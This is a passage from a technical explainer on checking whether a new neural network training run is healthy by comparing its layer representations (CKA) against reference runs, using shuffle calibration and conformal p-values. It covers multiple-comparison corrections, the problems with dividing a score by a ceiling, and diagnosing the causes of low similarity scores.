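Gröger and colleagues recommend at least 200 shuffles. These run quickly for CKA because each one only reorders an existing similarity matrix. On an older graphics card, 200 shuffles took 20 milliseconds per pair of layers. Procrustes distance and CCA require repeating the slow part of the calculation after every shuffle.

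Picking the best of many layer pairs inflates the score further. Two networks with 12 layers each have 144 pairs, and the highest of 144 chance scores will be well above their average. To correct for this, a researcher can apply the same shuffle to every layer of the second network, recalculate all 144 scores and keep only the highest. Repeating this for 200 different shuffles shows how high the best score would be by chance. Calibrating each pair separately doesn't correct for picking the best one. No correction is needed if the researcher compares only corresponding layers, chosen in advance.

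The shuffles must also account for any grouping of the inputs. For example, if the inputs are words from 100 documents, words from the same document tend to have similar representations within each network. Gröger and colleagues advise shuffling within groups or moving whole groups together.

The calibration tests only whether two layers are related at all, which is a very weak check for a training run. Gröger and colleagues compared 204 pairs of networks, each pairing an image network with a text network. All 204 pairs were significantly similar, and most had the lowest p-value possible with 500 shuffles, about 0.002. Since networks this different pass the test, a damaged classifier will almost certainly pass it when compared with a healthy copy. Only reference runs can show whether the new run is as similar to healthy runs as they are to one another.

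### An example with ten reference runs

Suppose a researcher has ten healthy reference runs and one new run. At each layer, the researcher calculates the debiased CKA between every pair of the eleven runs, then scores each run by its mean similarity to the other ten:

$$r_i = \frac{1}{10} \sum_{j \neq i} s_{ij}.$$

Scoring all eleven runs the same way keeps the comparison fair. *Collective Outlier Detection and Enumeration with Conformalized Closed Testing* (2023) explains that a score may depend on the whole pool of reference and test items, as long as it doesn't depend on which are which. If the new run is healthy, it is then equally likely to have any of the eleven ranks.

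The p-value comes from this ranking. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, study the general form,

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{\text{reference runs with } r_i \le r_{\text{new}}\}}{n + 1},$$

where $n$ is the number of reference runs. The invented results are:

| Layer | Reference runs, lowest to highest | New run | Reference runs at or below it | p-value |
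|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.95–0.97 | 0.96 | 4 | 5/11 = 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.91–0.94 | 0.92 | 3 | 4/11 = 0.36 |
| 6 | 0.86–0.90 | 0.81 | 0 | 1/11 = 0.09 |
| 8 | 0.80–0.86 | 0.62 | 0 | 1/11 = 0.09 |

The new run looks normal in the early layers but scores lower than all ten reference runs in the later ones. Even at layer 8, the p-value is 0.09, because with ten reference runs it can't go below 1/11, however bad the new run is. Reaching 0.05 would take at least 19 reference runs, and 0.01 at least 99.

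The p-value depends only on rank, so it is the same for layers 6 and 8, even though the new run is 0.05 below the lowest reference at one and 0.18 below at the other. The larger gap is clearly more worrying, but giving it a smaller p-value would require an assumption about how often healthy runs score very low, and ten runs are too few to check that assumption.

It might seem that the ten reference runs provide 45 observations, one for each pair, and so a minimum p-value of 1/46. But the pairs are not independent, because each run appears in nine of them. A single unusual reference run would lower nine scores at once. Neuroscientists have the same problem when they correlate brain activity between people. *Inter-Subject Correlation in fMRI* has 666 correlations from only 37 people and uses a resampling test to allow for the dependence. *Inter-subject synchrony as an index of functional specialization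 in early childhood* fits a statistical model with a separate effect for each person, which for training runs would be

$$s_{ij} = \mu + a_i + a_j + e_{ij}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $a_i$ is how much run $i$ tends to agree with other runs, and $e_{ij}$ is the part specific to that pair. If most of the variation comes from the runs, the average of the 45 scores has nine times the variance that 45 independent observations would give, so its standard error is three times as large.

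Testing several layers also increases the number of false alarms. A healthy run has a 1 in 11 chance of ranking last at any given layer, so over four independent layers it would rank last at least once 32% of the time. Results from real layers are correlated, so the figure would be lower, but still above 9%. One remedy is similar to the correction for the best of many pairs. At each layer, the researcher measures how far each run falls below the median of all eleven, relative to their typical spread. Each run's score is its largest shortfall at any layer, and the researcher ranks the eleven runs once by this score. In the example, the new run would come last, with a p-value of 1/11 for the whole network.

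Bates and colleagues point out that such p-values are correct only on average over many possible sets of reference runs, so a researcher's one set may give too many false alarms. Suppose the rule is to flag any run that scores below all ten references, and that the scores are independent. The average false alarm rate is then 9%, but about one in nine sets of ten references would have a rate above 20%. Reusing a set also makes the results for different new runs correlated, so an unlucky set can produce several false alarms.

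### The problem with dividing by a ceiling

Dividing the new run's similarity by the typical similarity among the reference runs would give a convenient single number. At layer 8 this might be 0.62/0.83, or 75% of the typical value for healthy runs. Neuroscientists often compare scores with a similar ceiling, an estimate of the highest agreement possible with noisy data.

*Alignment De-Identifies Without Aligning* (Notaro, Rossato and Puthusserypady, 2026) describes a case in which dividing agreement by the ceiling would be misleading. The researchers trained networks on existing recordings of electrical brain activity from 19 people who imagined different movements, with an extra objective, based on CKA, that was meant to make different people's representations more alike. At the strongest setting, agreement between people fell from 0.153 to 0.135. The ceiling, which measures how well each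 person's pattern matches the average of the others, fell by a larger proportion, from 0.326 to 0.252, so agreement divided by the ceiling rose from 0.47 to 0.54, as if the method had worked. The size of these changes is uncertain because the averages come from only three seeds and the results varied a lot between them.

In a test on artificial data with a known true agreement of 0.30, a flexible alignment method raised the measured agreement from 0.46 to 0.84 and the ceiling from 0.63 to 0.90. The measured agreement moved closer to the ceiling but further from the true value.

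The same could happen with training runs. If a few faulty reference runs lowered the typical similarity among them to 0.65, the new run's score of 0.62 would be 95% of the ceiling and look healthy. Notaro and colleagues recommend reporting the agreement, the ceiling and the difference together. For a training run, that means giving the new run's score and the range of the reference runs, as in the table above.

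### Finding the cause of a low score

A quick first step is to repeat the comparison with a neighbouring checkpoint and a second set of inputs. This can rule out a damaged file or an unlucky choice of inputs.

The next possibility is that a few inputs dominate the layer, as the images with blue or white backgrounds did in large classifiers. To test this, the researcher finds the inputs with the largest values along each layer's first principal component, removes them and recalculates every score, including those in the baseline. The comparison has to leave out the dominant inputs of all eleven runs, so removing 1% for each run could remove up to 11% of the inputs. If the new run then falls within the baseline, a small group of inputs caused the low score. Those inputs are still worth looking at, since blank or corrupted files could have the same effect.

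Linear probes of the same kind, trained on the same layer of all eleven runs, can show whether that layer has lost useful information in the new run. If the new run's probes are much less accurate from layer 6 onwards, those layers have lost information about the labels or hold it in a form that a linear probe can't read. If accuracy is normal, the layer may only be arranging the inputs differently. A probe tests only the labels it is trained on, so a probe for animal species would not reveal that a network had stopped distinguishing indoor from outdoor scenes.

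The held-out data should include rare and difficult examples, and accuracy on these should be reported separately, because overall accuracy can hide large differences on them. The labels should come from a source other than the training files, in case those files contain the fault.

Comparing outputs example by example gives more detail. For each of the eleven runs, one can count the test images that only that run gets wrong. If the count is around 60 for each reference run and 300 for the new one, and most of the 300 belong to two classes, the labels of those classes are the first thing to check.

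This method finds large differences more easily than small ones. Nguyen and colleagues used 100 seeds to compare the predictions of wide and deep classifiers with similar overall accuracy on ImageNet. Accuracy differed significantly for 419 of the 1,000 classes, but the differences were small. For example, the wide networks scored 74.9% on buildings, other structures and landforms, compared with 74.6% for the deep ones. Ten reference runs would not be enough to detect a difference of 0.3 percentage points.

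The fault is not always in the layer where the score first drops, because training adjusts all the layers together. Wrong labels, for example, can leave the early layers looking normal. If the cause is still unclear, the researcher can train the new configuration again with another seed. If the second run matches the references, the first probably suffered from instability or a one-off error. If the two new runs match each other but not the references, something in the code, data or settings has probably changed.

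### When reference runs cost too much

Training ten reference runs takes ten times as much compute as the run they check. This is practical for a small image classifier, and Nguyen and colleagues trained ten seeds of each architecture for their CKA comparisons, but it is rarely practical for a large language model. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) used about 1.07 trillion tokens for one group of experiments on models with three billion parameters. Repeating all of them would have taken too much compute, so the study used three seeds for the most important configuration and one for each of the others. With three reference runs, the comparison can still reveal a large drop, but it is a weak statistical test because the lowest possible p-value is 1/4.

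Comparing checkpoints from the same run is better suited to finding sudden changes within that run than to setting a baseline for new ones. If the similarity between consecutive checkpoints is steady for 50,000 steps and then drops sharply, the researcher can start by examining the steps around the drop. *Signal and Noise* (2025) proposes estimating the noise in a language model's benchmark scores from its last few checkpoints, because training large models with many seeds takes too much compute. This method does not carry over well to layer similarity. Neighbouring checkpoints share most of their training, so their layers should be much more alike than those of two seeds, and a baseline made from them would flag nearly every healthy run.

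Another option is to train smaller models with the same code and data, which can expose some bugs with little compute. For one recipe, van der Wal and colleagues have already published models trained from ten seeds at each of five sizes. Similarity scores from small models can't serve as the baseline for a large model, though, because agreement between healthy runs changes with width.

A researcher could also stop the reference runs early. Ten runs that each cover the first tenth of training use as much compute as one full run, and they give a baseline for the right architecture, data and width. These short runs need the same learning-rate schedule as the full run, not one shortened to fit. The baseline could reveal a bug that is present from the start, but not an instability that begins halfway through. Its range of similarity scores may also be wide, because the representations of healthy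 language models can differ more early in training than they do later.
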